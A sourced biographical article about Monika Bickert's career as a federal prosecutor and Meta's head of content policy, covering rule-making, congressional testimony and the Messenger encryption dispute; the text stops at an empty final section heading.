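# Monika Bickert: from federal prosecutor to head of content policy at Meta

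## Law school, the Justice Department and the move to Facebook, to 2013

Monika Bickert, an American lawyer, led Facebook's content policy team from 2013 to 2026. Content policy is the set of rules a platform makes about what people may post, advertise or earn money from. Bickert had previously spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in Washington, DC, and Chicago, and had also worked as a legal advisor at the US embassy in Bangkok. She joined Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, as a lawyer in 2012, before moving into content policy. By the time she left, her role also covered Instagram and WhatsApp, according to *Monika L. Bickert*, her faculty page at Harvard Law School, where she is a visiting professor.

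Most of the dates below come from that page. The year 2013 comes from *Monika Bickert*, a biography on the site of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's internet research centre. Her last month at Meta comes from BTW Media, a technology news site, which relayed a Reuters report that she would stay until August 2026.

| Dates | Post | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 years, start and end not given | Assistant United States Attorney, Washington, DC, and Chicago | Harvard Law School |
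| Before 2012, years not given | Resident legal advisor, US embassy, Bangkok | Harvard Law School |
| 2012 to 2013 | Lead security counsel, Facebook | Harvard Law School; Berkman Klein Center |
| 2013 to August 2026 | Leader of the content policy team, Facebook, later Meta (titles varied) | Berkman Klein Center; BTW Media |
| 2026–2027 | Visiting Professor of Law and Klinsky Visiting Professor of Practice, Harvard Law School | Harvard Law School |

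### One job, several titles

Sources from 2018 and 2019 call Bickert both "Head" and "Vice President", so the two titles were not successive ranks, at least in those years. In her July 2018 statement to the House Judiciary Committee, *Testimony of Monika Bickert*, she called herself Vice President for Global Policy Management, but the committee's record of the hearing listed her as Head of Global Policy Management (House Judiciary Committee, 2018). Journalists that year also used "head", including Madrigal (2018) in *Inside Facebook's Fast-Growing Content-Moderation Effort* and Hinchliffe (2018) in *#MeToo Shows Facebook's Potential for Good, Exec Says*. Her June 2019 statement to the House Homeland Security Committee, also titled *Testimony of Monika Bickert*, has "Head" under her name at the top and "Vice President" in the first paragraph.

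Bickert's title did not always include counterterrorism. When she appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2019, she was Vice President for Global Policy Management and Counterterrorism. By January 2020, when she appeared before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, she was Vice President for Global Policy Management, though she still described counterterrorism as part of her work. An undated speaker biography, the Aspen Ideas Festival's *Monika Bickert*, lists her as Head of Product Policy and Counterterrorism.

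"Product policy" was also her own phrase in the 2018 and 2019 statements. In January 2020 she wrote "content policy" instead, and by that October her title was Vice President for Content Policy. That title appears in the biography below her guest post for a Duke University law blog, *Facebook's Monika Bickert on private sector national security-related opportunities for lawyers*. Harvard Law School and the Berkman Klein Center also use it, although the center advertised a November 2022 event with her under her old title, "Head of Global Policy Management". Bickert treated all of this as a single job, writing in the guest post that she was "still in the same job" after seven years.

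### Becoming a prosecutor

Bickert earned a B.A. at Rice University in Houston and then a J.D. at Harvard. She studied economics and English at Rice, according to biographies on the websites of the Family Online Safety Institute and the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity event. Bickert wrote in 2020 that as a law student she had expected to spend her whole career in public service.

In CAFE's podcast episode *Cyber Space ft. Monika Bickert*, Bickert told John Carlin, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, that she had wanted to work in criminal law but had not known on which side. She applied to be both a federal defender, who represents people facing federal charges who cannot afford a lawyer, and a federal prosecutor, who brings those charges. Both jobs involve time in court, which seems to have been the attraction: "I wanted to be doing trials."

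She became a prosecutor straight after a judicial clerkship, in which a new lawyer spends usually a year or two researching cases and drafting opinions for a judge. She started earlier than many federal prosecutors, who first spend some years at a law firm.

She was an Assistant United States Attorney. The Justice Department has an office in each federal court district, led by a United States Attorney whom the president appoints, and the assistants handle the cases. Some bring or defend civil suits for the government. Those who prosecute crimes work with investigators from agencies such as the FBI, ask judges for search warrants and wiretaps, and present evidence to a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to indict. Then they negotiate a guilty plea or try the case.

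New prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois, in Chicago, start in a General Crimes Section, according to an undated description by the office. They learn there on bank robbery, embezzlement, tax fraud, drug and gun cases, supervised by senior prosecutors. They then move to a specialised section, such as narcotics, violent crime, financial crimes, or public corruption and organised crime. The sections may have had other names when Bickert worked there. The office expects new prosecutors to stay at least four years. In November 2008 it had about 160 Assistant United States Attorneys for a district of 18 counties and roughly nine million people.

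The US Attorney's office in Washington is unusual because the District of Columbia is not a state and has no state prosecutors. Like the Chicago office, it brings federal cases in federal court, but it also prosecutes most local crimes committed by adults, including robberies and murders, in the city's Superior Court. In Chicago, the Cook County State's Attorney prosecutes those local crimes. A prosecutor in Washington may therefore spend years on street crime that a federal prosecutor in Illinois would rarely handle. It is unclear whether Bickert did, since her biographies mention only federal crimes.

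Those biographies describe her cases as ranging "from public corruption to gang-related violence" but name none of them. In Chicago, different sections handle those two subjects, so she either moved between sections or did some of this work in Washington. Madrigal wrote that Bickert went after corrupt government officials but also named no specific case.

### Operation Snakebite

Bickert is named as a prosecutor in at least one gang case. On June 21, 2006, the Chicago office announced charges against 47 people in a release headed *U.S. CHARGES 47 ALLEGED MICKEY COBRA GANG LEADERS AND ASSOCIATES IN CONSPIRACY*. It listed Assistant United States Attorneys Jake Ryan, Monika Bickert and Valarie Hays as representing the government, and Ryan and Bickert as the prosecutors reporters could call.

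The charges concerned the Dearborn Homes, an 800-unit public housing development on Chicago's South Side. Prosecutors alleged that the Mickey Cobras, a street gang, controlled the sale of heroin and other drugs in much of the development, using workers as young as 13 in round-the-clock shifts. Anyone who wanted to sell a brand of heroin there needed the leaders' permission, and all but the highest-ranking members also paid them a "street tax". The two brands that the alleged leader ran himself brought in $20,000 to $25,000 a day, according to the complaint.

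The investigation, code-named Operation Snakebite, had been running since 1999. Investigators used undercover officers, cooperating witnesses, and many wiretaps and searches. Before the day of the arrests they had seized or bought about four kilograms of heroin and 309 grams of fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. The fentanyl came from two arrests earlier in 2006. The county prosecutor had already charged both men, and the federal prosecutors now charged them again as members of the conspiracy.

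Conspiracy is the crime of agreeing to commit another crime. Unlike a series of local drug arrests, a federal conspiracy case could therefore use a single count to charge the alleged leader, his suppliers, the shift supervisors and the people who guarded the doors. Each of the 47 defendants faced a minimum of ten years in prison and a maximum of life if convicted.

One defendant was a Chicago police officer. Prosecutors accused him of searching police databases for a gang leader and warning him that he was wanted for questioning. They alleged that the warning was based on a fake alert that investigators had planted. The allegations add an element of official corruption to what was mainly a drug case. The release does not show which parts of the case Bickert handled.

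More than 400 officers took part in the arrests and searches that morning. The Drug Enforcement Administration's account, *29 Arrested in Chicago; Ties to Fentanyl-Laced Heroin Suspected* (2006), published the same day, matches the prosecutors' version of the investigation but names none of the three assistants. These were still allegations, and the U.S. Attorney's Office ended its release with the usual reminder that a complaint is not evidence of guilt.

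### Bangkok

At some point before 2012, Bickert was resident legal advisor at the US embassy in Thailand. Resident legal advisors are Justice Department lawyers who work from an embassy and help the host country's prosecutors, judges and police. They cannot bring cases there. They mostly provide training, advise on draft laws and procedure, and get officials in the two countries used to working together.

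Harvard Law School and most of her other biographies give her specialities as "Southeast Asian rule of law development and response to child exploitation and human trafficking". Rule of law development is a broad label for efforts to make courts and prosecutors work reliably and by published rules. Child exploitation and human trafficking often cross borders, with the victim in one country and the offender or the evidence in another, which is a reason for an American prosecutor to be in Bangkok. Child protection is also the clearest link between this work and her next job, because nearly every description of her early work at Facebook lists child safety first.

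The biographies don't make clear whether the 11 years as a prosecutor include her time in Bangkok. Read literally, "11 years in Washington, DC, and Chicago" excludes it, and several biographies introduce the prosecuting years with "also", as if they were separate. But people often summarize careers loosely, and an advisor normally remains a Justice Department lawyer. Eleven years before 2012 is 2001, so she must have started as a prosecutor by about then, or earlier if Bangkok was separate. The gang case shows that she was in Chicago in June 2006.

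### Two accounts of the move to Facebook

According to the official account, Facebook hired Bickert in 2012 as its lead security counsel, to advise on subjects such as child safety and data security. This was an in-house legal job, which meant advising the company on its legal position, not setting the rules for its users. She took over policy in 2013. In statements to Congress, she described her work as counsel as ranging from children's safety to cybersecurity (June 2019) and from children's safety to "interactions with law enforcement" (September 2019). Her years as a prosecutor were clearly useful experience for dealing with law enforcement.

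Bickert's own account, in the Duke guest post of October 2020, differs. After more than a decade as a federal prosecutor, she wrote, she had to move to California and find work outside government. The change was "rocky", and the first job she found "was not a good fit". She took some risks and applied for other jobs, and Facebook eventually hired her to lead policy management. There she was "suddenly" using her legal skills and her safety and security experience again. Her team drafted rules for identifying and removing dangerous users, and worked with the company's lawyers to report imminent physical threats to the police. She does not mention the role of lead security counsel, which appears in the official biography that the blog printed directly below her account.

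The job that fitted badly may have been the counsel job itself, and the "other jobs" she applied for may have included one in another part of Facebook. This explanation doesn't require an unrecorded employer. Carlin introduced her on CAFE as having spent her career in the Justice Department before she joined Facebook in 2012, and no biography lists anything in between.

Later in the same post, though, she counted herself among the members of her team who had "worked in private sector jobs that didn't touch on safety and security". That is a strange way to describe her job as lead security counsel, which by her own testimony dealt with children's safety and cybersecurity. It would fit a short spell at another company between the Justice Department and Facebook. Even then, her account would leave out a step, because she would have returned to safety work when she took the counsel job in 2012,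 not the policy job a year later.

The second reading looks somewhat more likely. The post was career advice urging law students not to give up, and a writer with that purpose might well describe two moves as one. The name of the first employer would settle the question, but neither her account nor the biographies give it.

Both versions date her takeover of policy to 2013. The Berkman Klein Center gives that year, and the other version places it seven years before October 2020. The team had fewer than ten employees when she took charge.

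## Writing Facebook's rules on speech, 2013 to 2019

### The job and its size

Facebook's early rules for its moderators fitted on one page. Dave Willner, who headed content policy from 2010 to 2013, recalled that the page told them to take down anything that made them uncomfortable. He was speaking to Vice's technology site, Motherboard, for the August 2018 investigation *The Impossible Job*. When Facebook tested letting moderators use their own judgment, he said, two people looking at the same posts often disagreed.

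The company therefore moved to detailed written criteria, and Bickert kept that approach. She told Vice that reviewers checked each post against a list of criteria and removed it if it met them, rather than deciding whether it was hateful. The aim was for reviewers in California and Dublin to reach the same answer.

In April 2018, Bickert's team worked from 11 offices and included a former rape crisis counsellor, a teacher, a human rights lawyer and an academic who had spent her career studying hate organisations. By 2020 it had grown to more than 200 people. Bickert said that year that her job included writing the rules and overseeing how reviewers applied them.

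A far larger workforce moderated content, applying the rules to individual posts. Facebook had 12 moderators in 2009, for more than 120 million users. By April 2018 it had more than 7,500 reviewers, up over 40% in a year, according to Bickert's *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018). That December, Facebook (2018) put the number at about 15,000, working in over 50 languages. Many were contractors or worked for outside companies. Vice reported that reviewers faced more than 10 million potentially rule-breaking posts a week and that Facebook wanted an error rate below 1%. A 1% error rate would mean more than 100,000 wrong decisions a week.

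### What Facebook published, 2015 to 2018

For most of this period, users could read only a general version of the rules. In March 2015 Facebook issued a fuller text of its Community Standards, the published rules on what users may post. Bickert and Sonderby (2015), in *Explaining Our Community Standards and Approach to Government Requests*, wrote that the new text added detail on subjects such as nudity, bullying and hate speech but did not change the policies themselves. Bickert told the BBC that people who reported a post and learned that it broke no rule often wrote back confused (*Facebook revamps its takedown guidelines*, The Daily Star). The new text also made clear that Facebook banned praise of terrorist groups as well as the groups themselves.

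Bickert and Sonderby, a Facebook deputy general counsel, also explained how Facebook handled posts that followed its rules but broke a country's laws, giving blasphemy as an example. Facebook would hide such a post in that country and leave it up elsewhere. It restricted 9,707 pieces of content under local laws in the second half of 2014.

In June 2017, after a run of attacks had led people to question the role of technology companies, *How We Counter Terrorism* (Bickert and Fishman, 2017) described for the first time how Facebook used AI to find terrorist content. Bickert wrote it with Brian Fishman, who managed the company's counterterrorism policy. Facebook's rule was to remove terrorists and posts supporting terrorism, and to alert the authorities to imminent harm, according to the passages quoted in CDRinfo's *Facebook Outlines Measures to Remove Terrorist Content* (2017). A follow-up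 that November, *Are We Winning the War On Terrorism Online?* (Bickert and Fishman, 2017), noted that terrorist groups spread their efforts across many online services.

By August 2018 Facebook had told Vice that software, not users, found 99.5% of the terrorist content and 38% of the hate speech the company removed. These percentages cover only what Facebook took down, so they don't show how much it missed.

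The biggest release came in April 2018, when Facebook published the internal guidelines its reviewers used. The Guardian had already printed leaked documents in 2017, which caused an outcry because they allowed some vague threats of violence, according to CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018). Bickert said Facebook published the guidelines so that people could see where it drew its lines and experts could criticise the details.

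She also announced that users could appeal the removal of a single post for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence, and that a person would review the post, typically within 24 hours. Until then, users could appeal only when Facebook removed a whole profile, Page or group. People who had reported a post that Facebook left up still could not appeal, though Bickert said the company was working on a way for them to do so.

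Bickert wrote that the public standards now "closely mirror" the internal guidelines. Four months later Vice, which had hundreds of pages of leaked training documents, found that the two still differed in ways that mattered to users. The public standards did not always specify which words or images made a post a violation, or how many violations would lead to someone losing their account.

### How a rule changed

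Bickert started a meeting, held every two weeks, at which staff debated changes to the rules, and she chaired it. Facebook called it the Content Standards Forum and later the Product Policy Forum. The fullest outside account comes from two German media scholars, Kettemann and Schulz (2020), in *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion*. Kettemann sat in on the team's meetings for a week in August 2019. Facebook checked the paper for confidential information before publication but asked for no cuts. Their account and the company's own minutes give roughly this sequence:

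1. Someone spots a problem. Reviewers may keep meeting posts that the rules don't cover, or an outside group may complain.
2. A specialist on the content policy team presents a "heads up" at the forum, a short introduction to the problem.
3. The specialist convenes working groups from other departments, such as legal and operations, while colleagues consult academics and advocacy groups. Staff also label real posts to see which ones would stay up under a changed rule, as Facebook (2019) explained at one forum.
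4. Senior management gives its view.
5. The specialist returns to the forum with several options, usually including no change, and recommends one.
6. If the forum adopts a change, the team settles the wording, prepares training material and trains reviewers. Facebook then updates the Community Standards.

The forum could pass proposals without a vote. At the meeting of 13 November 2018, the first for which Facebook released minutes, discussion of a new spam rule closed with the words "Unless there are objections", meaning the proposal would pass if nobody objected, according to Facebook's *Content Standards Forum* (2018). By 2019 about 30 people attended at headquarters and some 75 joined from other offices.

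The next month, Facebook's *Content Standards Forum* debated the meaning of "terrorism", according to its December minutes. Facebook's definition covered any non-governmental group that used planned violence to intimidate people or governments for a political, religious or ideological aim. That could include rebels who fought only soldiers. After six working groups and 16 outside consultations, staff presented four possible definitions and recommended one that centred on attacks on civilians and serious damage to property, with a separate category for other armed groups. The change would affect how groups were labelled, but Facebook would still remove praise for both kinds.

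One participant worried that the experts consulted were too alike and seemed to include people who "make a career out of studying Muslim terrorists". The discussion ended with a proposal to approve the definition on condition that the team seek more views, including from its Africa staff and a UN special rapporteur.

Outside groups advised Facebook on its speech rules but did not draft them. Peter Stern, who managed Facebook's relations with these groups, told Vice that he could not think of one that had written any policy, which he called "our work."

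Later that December, The New York Times described Facebook's rule-making as ad hoc. The company disputed this and pointed to the forum. The minutes support Facebook's position for planned changes. But the rules had largely grown out of emergencies, according to Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University who studies moderation and who spoke to Vice. In 2018 Facebook still handled its most urgent cases outside the forum.

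### Where her authority ended

Bickert's team wrote the rules, the operations department ran the reviewers, and product teams built the software that found suspect posts. Ellen Silver, then a vice president of operations, described this division of work in *Who Reviews Objectionable Content on Facebook* in July 2018. Her department gave reviewers at least 80 hours of training with an instructor and audited a sample of their decisions each week.

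The other departments limited what Bickert's team could write. A subtle rule is of little use if thousands of reviewers apply it differently. Guy Rosen, a vice president of product management, told Vice that each added exception might bring "lower accuracy and more errors".

Urgent or politically sensitive posts went to a separate group called Risk and Response, which worked with the policy and communications teams to decide what to do about each one. The policy team then tried to write a rule for similar posts.

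Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, were above them all. A former employee called Sandberg "the court's highest authority" on moderation in the early years. In 2018 she set up a weekly meeting on difficult cases, whose members chose what to send to Zuckerberg. In 2017 she had urged the company to widen its hate speech rules, which led to six to eight months of working groups. After she encouraged it further, Facebook began removing attacks on "women drivers". It had previously protected women but not women drivers, because drivers were not a protected group.

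Kettemann and Schulz heard that Bickert would "take it to Mark" when an issue required it, but they could not establish when the company's leaders usually stepped in. They never heard anyone argue for or against a rule on commercial grounds, though they acknowledged that this might happen in meetings they did not attend. Bickert seems to have controlled the ordinary process, while her superiors could set its agenda or take over a hard case.

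### "Men are scum"

By 2017 Facebook was removing posts in which women wrote "men are scum" or "men are trash", often in discussions of sexual abuse. It suspended the comedian Marcia Belsky for 30 days for such a comment, according to The Next Web. Vanity Fair used "men are scum" in the title of a 2019 article by Simon Van Zuylen-Wood, who spent months with Bickert's team, as Facebook's *What Kind of Society Is it Going to Be?* noted.

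The removals followed from Facebook's definition of hate speech. Facebook's *Who Should Decide What Is Hate Speech in an Online Global Community?* (2017) defined it as a direct attack on people based on "protected characteristics". Gender was one of these characteristics, and the company protected all genders alike. A spokesperson told the Guardian that Facebook allowed people to discuss harassment angrily but not to "attack others simply on the basis of their gender", in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

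Critics thought this equal treatment ignored who was abusing whom. In *Men Are Scum*, Nurik (2019) interviewed people in the protest movement of the same name and described content moderation processes as often "unclear, subjective, and discriminatory".

On 29 January 2019, Bickert's forum discussed whether Facebook should treat gender differently from other protected characteristics, according to speaker notes the company published (Facebook, 2019). Facebook's research had found that people saw "boys are gross" as less severe than "the trans community is gross", but both statements broke the rules.

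Whether Facebook removed an attack depended partly on how severe it judged the attack to be. Tier 1 covered violent and dehumanising speech, including "men are trash". Tiers 2 and 3 covered milder attacks, such as statements of inferiority, expressions of disgust and calls for exclusion. Facebook removed attacks in all three tiers when they targeted a protected characteristic. For a "quasi-protected" characteristic, such as immigration status, it removed only Tier 1 attacks.

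The working group considered a looser rule that would have left up both "men are trash" and a comment attacking someone as a "narcissistic male". It also considered making gender quasi-protected. Facebook would then still have removed "men are trash". It would also have removed more attacks on men than on women, because in the posts staff had labelled, men received more of the Tier 1 attacks and women more of the milder ones.

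Another difficulty was that transgender people often faced Tier 2 and 3 attacks, which Facebook would have stopped removing if gender became quasi-protected. The group had tried to limit its review to speech about men and women, but reviewers found it hard to separate attacks on transgender people from other attacks on gender.

Outside experts disagreed. Some wanted more protection for women than for men, and others wanted less protection for everyone. Many women's groups supported the existing rule because they feared a backlash against special treatment. Even many of those who had criticized Facebook over "men are trash" objected less to the rule than to its uneven enforcement.

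The working group recommended leaving the rule alone, and nobody in the recorded discussion objected. In May 2019 staff brought a related proposal to Facebook's *Product Policy Forum* (2019) on distinguishing statements about people's behaviour from generalisations about a group. The dispute continued after both meetings. After Facebook became Meta, the Oversight Board, which the company set up and funds to review its content decisions, found that Meta had wrongly removed a post about men's violence against women. The board read the post as a qualified statement, not an attack on all men.

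### One set of rules for every country

Bickert used the same even-handed reasoning to defend a more controversial rule. In 2018 Facebook banned white supremacy but allowed praise of white nationalism and white separatism. She told Vice that her team always asked, "What if different groups engaged in that same sort of speech?" A spokesperson said a broader ban might also cover Black separatists and the Basque movement. The historian Ibram X. Kendi replied that white supremacists had long used white separatism as a respectable disguise. In March 2019, seven months after Bickert defended the distinction, Facebook banned praise of white nationalism and white separatism, according to headlines on Fortune's *hate speech* page.

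Many academics doubted that one set of speech rules could work worldwide. Klonick asked how Facebook would find anyone to advise on the harassment of a small tribal group in Cameroon. At a Harvard event in September 2017, held after a talk by Bickert, the researchers Desmond Patton and Jenny Korn said that the language of threats and hate keeps changing and depends heavily on context, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How Facebook Tries to Regulate Postings Made by Two Billion People*. Kettemann and Schulz worried that Facebook might consult mostly people who shared a Western, individual view of rights. Facebook's research staff told them they knew of the problem.

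Bickert conceded much of this. She told Vice that not every culture would agree with where Facebook drew its lines, but that common rules let people "interact across borders", and the company could listen to objections and be open about where the lines were. Reviewers sometimes received extra slides on local context. Kettemann and Schulz quote her telling Vanity Fair that she didn't think her team would ever "craft the perfect set of policies".

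This defends global rules as workable, which is a weaker claim than calling them right for each place. Facebook made exceptions by country, but mainly under legal pressure. For example, it blocked Holocaust denial only where a government actively enforced a law against it. A threatened minority could not expect a similar exception if its government had no interest in protecting it.

### Myanmar

Facebook's worst failure of the period involved such a minority, the Rohingya of Myanmar. In September 2018 UN investigators found that the platform had played a significant role in stoking atrocities by letting hate speech and misinformation against the Rohingya spread. The investigators called the company's response "slow and ineffective" and wanted Myanmar's top army commanders prosecuted for genocide. Facebook representatives had received warnings as early as 2015, according to *Facebook Executive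 Monika Bickert* (Robiou, 2018), an article for the PBS documentary series Frontline.

Bickert told Frontline that Facebook needed to find and remove violating content quickly, and said "we've been too slow to do that in some situations". Frontline presented the remark as covering Myanmar, though the quoted words do not mention it. In it, she faulted Facebook's enforcement rather than its rules.

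Vice, citing Reuters, noted that Facebook had launched in Myanmar in 2011 but until recently had employed few reviewers who spoke Burmese. Rosen said that Facebook's software could not yet detect hate speech in the language, partly because people there used a font incompatible with the international standard for text.

But some of the delay was in policy. Facebook did not designate Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group in Myanmar, as a hate organisation until April 2018. Bickert's team reviewed and recommended such designations for criminal organisations, and probably did so for hate groups too. In its December 2018 reply to The New York Times, Facebook admitted that an outdated training document had remained in circulation after the decision. The company denied that this had kept the group on the platform.

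Bickert told Frontline that Facebook had since made more progress than she had expected in hiring language specialists and detecting violations, but still had "a lot of work to do". Asked who holds the company to account, she said its 2.2 billion users, who would leave if they did not feel safe. The threat of users leaving is a poor safeguard against incitement, because the people spreading it have no reason to leave and its victims may not use Facebook at all.

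## Public defence and private dissent, 2018 to 2021

From 2018 Bickert regularly answered to legislators for Facebook's rules. In a March 2026 Reuters report, *Meta's longtime content policy chief Bickert leaving to teach at Harvard*, Horwitz described her as the company's public face in controversies over political content and teenagers' mental health. In March 2019 she privately called the company's plan to encrypt Messenger, Facebook's messaging service, "so irresponsible", but in January 2021 she defended the plan to British MPs. Her 2019 remark became public only in 2026, through a lawsuit.

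### The House Judiciary Committee, July 2018

On 17 July 2018 Bickert testified before the House Judiciary Committee alongside executives from YouTube and Twitter. The committee's Republican majority wanted to know whether the platforms suppressed conservative views. According to the hearing transcript, *Facebook, Google and Twitter* (2018), the chairman, Bob Goodlatte, began with a Texas newspaper's post of an excerpt from the Declaration of Independence. Facebook had blocked the post as hate speech just before the Fourth of July, then restored it after a public outcry.

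Other Republicans complained about conservative publishers' reach on Facebook. Steve King said that the founder of Gateway Pundit, a right-wing website, had seen his Facebook traffic fall by 54% between 2016 and 2018. Lamar Smith said a new ranking algorithm had reduced conservative publishers' readership while hardly affecting that of liberal publishers. In April, the committee had also heard from Diamond and Silk, two pro-Trump video bloggers. Facebook had sent them a message that month calling their page "dangerous".

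Most Democrats called the alleged bias imaginary, and several accused Facebook of giving in to conservatives. The company had hired Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, to look for bias against the right, but had not hired a former Democratic member of Congress to look for bias against the left. Ted Deutch, who represented Parkland, Florida, asked why Facebook had not banned Infowars, a conspiracy site whose founder had claimed that survivors of the town's school shooting were actors. Karen Bass asked about Black activists who had lost posts or accounts after speaking out about racial injustice.

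In her written testimony, Bickert said that Facebook removed posts that broke its rules, then ranked the rest for each user based on things like the user's friends, groups and past behaviour. An American user had thousands of possible stories on a given day and saw about 220. She told King that no employee decided where a particular post would appear in someone's feed, though she agreed that people wrote the algorithms.

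News that fact-checkers rated false stayed on Facebook but reached fewer people. Five organisations did this work in the United States: the Associated Press, Factcheck.org, PolitiFact, Snopes and The Weekly Standard. If any of them rated a story true, Facebook did not demote it. Hakeem Jeffries objected that the list had a conservative magazine and no progressive equivalent, while Ted Poe called Snopes left-wing. When Poe pressed Bickert to define fake news, she gave no definition and said that sharing false information did not break Facebook's rules.

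Bickert apologised personally to Diamond and Silk, wrote that Facebook had wrongly removed posts from both ends of the political spectrum, and accepted that it would always make some errors. She also said the company had been too slow to catch accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency around the 2016 election.

Her weakest answers were about when Facebook would remove a whole page. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, had her read out two posts encouraging more attacks like the shooting at a Republican baseball practice. They came from a page called Milkshakes Against the Republican Party. Bickert said any call for violence broke the rules. Gaetz then produced a reply in which Facebook told his staff that the content didn't go against a specific standard. After he raised the posts with executives in California, the company deleted them but kept the page.

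Bickert explained that Facebook removed a page once it passed a threshold, which varied with the severity of the violations, but she gave no number. Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, had received much the same answer about Infowars, and he and Gaetz ended the hearing in agreement. Their complaint had merit, because her answers did not make clear how many calls for violence a page could post before Facebook removed it.

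There was much less evidence on political bias. Zoe Lofgren cited an analysis by the data firm NewsWhip in which conservative news sites drew three times as much engagement as liberal ones. This makes it hard to believe that Facebook was suppressing conservative news, but an unfair rule can still reduce a popular site's readership. A proper test would compare how often Facebook wrongly removed or demoted posts from each side. Nobody at the hearing offered such a comparison, and Bickert could only point to reviews that were still under way. Columbia Journalism Review's *Republicans still convinced Facebook and Twitter are biased against them* (2018) predicted that many Republicans would keep believing in the bias no matter what happened.

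### Later hearings and the case for regulation

Bickert's later appearances included:

- June 2019, House Homeland Security Committee: terrorist content and misinformation.
- September 2019, Senate Commerce Committee: mass violence and extremism.
- January 2020, House Energy and Commerce subcommittee: deepfakes and other online deception.
- 20 January 2021, House of Commons Home Affairs Committee: online harms, including extremism, people smuggling and child abuse.

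Legislators increasingly wanted to know what a law on social media should require. In 2018 Bickert had defended Section 230, the 1996 American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. She called it essential, but told the House Judiciary Committee that Facebook would be happy to discuss regulation and hoped to help guide it.

In February 2020 Facebook published a white paper under her name, "Charting a Way Forward". The next year she described it to the Home Affairs Committee as the company's view of some possible models, according to UK Parliament's transcript. She said the first step was to make companies accountable through transparency and through systems that a regulator could check. The regulator would then judge how well a company ran its moderation overall, rather than rule on individual posts.

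She therefore welcomed the British government's plans for an online harms law, which focused on systems and processes. She thought the hard part was writing rules precise enough to follow but flexible enough to cope with sudden changes in what people say online, such as those brought by Covid-19 and the rise of white nationalism. She was less enthusiastic about letting a regulator inspect algorithms. She said much of the code was proprietary and that it would not make sense even to her after nine years at the company. She preferred to have platforms explain their rules for recommending and demoting posts.

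This approach suited Facebook, which already published its rules and quarterly figures on removals. A weakness of the approach came up in the same hearing. The committee's chair cited a report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that half of designated US white supremacist organisations had a presence on Facebook. Bickert replied several times that Facebook did not allow such groups. Diane Abbott, a Labour MP, pointed out that a ban does not prove the groups are gone. Bickert then said that Facebook itself found about 99% of the content it removed under its terrorism and dangerous organisations rules. That figure, like those the company gave in 2018, does not count banned content that Facebook failed to remove.

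Abbott also asked who had decided to block Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol two weeks earlier. Bickert said she had been involved, along with senior leaders, and that Mark Zuckerberg was ultimately responsible for every company decision. She would not say who had made the final decision in this case. Abbott accused Facebook's leaders of evading responsibility.

### "A bad thing as a company"

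The toughest questions that day were about end-to-end encryption, which allows only the sender's and recipient's devices to read a message. Platforms find much child abuse material by comparing users' images with digital fingerprints, called hashes, of images that investigators have already identified. A platform cannot do this on its own servers if it is unable to read the messages.

In March 2019 Zuckerberg was preparing to announce that Facebook would encrypt Messenger, as it already did WhatsApp. "We are about to do a bad thing as a company," Bickert wrote in an internal chat, according to Reuters' *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'*, published on 23 February 2026.

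BusinessWorld, which carried the Reuters report, quotes more of what she wrote. She accused the company of "gross misstatements of our ability to conduct safety operations". She said she was "not very invested in helping him sell this", referring to Zuckerberg's efforts to promote encryption as a privacy measure. She added that with encryption there was "no way to find the terror attack planning or child exploitation" and refer it to the police unprompted.

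Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, worried more specifically about how Facebook let people find strangers, including children, and then move easily to Messenger. WhatsApp had no social network attached, so she expected an encrypted Messenger to be "far, far worse" than anything the company had seen on WhatsApp.

According to an internal briefing document from February 2019, the company sent 18.4 million reports of child nudity and sexual exploitation imagery in 2018 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. The document estimated that with Messenger encrypted, the company would have sent 6.4 million, 65% fewer. A later update listed cases in which the company could not have volunteered data to the police: 600 of child exploitation, 1,454 of sextortion (blackmail using sexual images), 152 of terrorism and nine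 threatened school shootings.

Many reports can concern one image that people keep sharing, so a 65% fall in reports doesn't mean that 65% of victims would have gone unnoticed. The estimate was also for Messenger as it worked in 2018, with encryption added but no new safeguards. The list of cases is probably a better guide than these numbers to what was at stake.

### The same plan, in public

By January 2021 Facebook had announced the plan but had not carried it out. The Home Affairs Committee's chair told Bickert that, according to the National Crime Agency's assessment, Facebook's reports led to more than 2,500 arrests in the UK and helped protect almost 3,000 children. The chair asked her how many of those cases would disappear.

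Bickert said she didn't know. She expected the number of reports to go down, though partly because Facebook would keep more offenders off its services. She said it would look for suspicious patterns in who contacted whom, use what it could still see on public profiles, and encourage people to report abuse. The chair called this "hopelessly naive" and asked whether Facebook would have any way to notice two people privately exchanging a known abuse image if nothing in their profiles was suspicious. Bickert accepted that Facebook could not report content it was unable to see.

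On the technical point, she told MPs much the same as she had told colleagues in 2019, but she now defended the plan. She described it as the industry standard and as protection against hacking and identity theft, which she said British adults named as the online crimes that worried them most. She added that she did not think there was a clear answer on how to keep people safest.

The chair told Bickert that NCMEC expected Facebook's reports to fall by 70%, and asked for the company's own estimate. "I do not have an estimate for you," she replied. According to the court documents, Facebook had made one two years earlier, and it was close to NCMEC's. The published accounts do not show whether Bickert had seen it, and she may have meant that nobody had a forecast for the system Facebook was now designing. Either way, the committee did not learn of the earlier estimate.

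Messenger and Instagram got encrypted messaging in 2023. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company first developed new safety features because of the concerns Bickert and Davis raised in 2019. These included special accounts for minors, which stop adults they don't know from starting a conversation with them. Users can still report messages to Meta.

This is a reasonable reply to Davis, who feared that adults would meet children on Facebook and groom them on Messenger. It is a weaker reply to the case the chair described, because two adults trading images have no reason to report each other.

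### The New Mexico case

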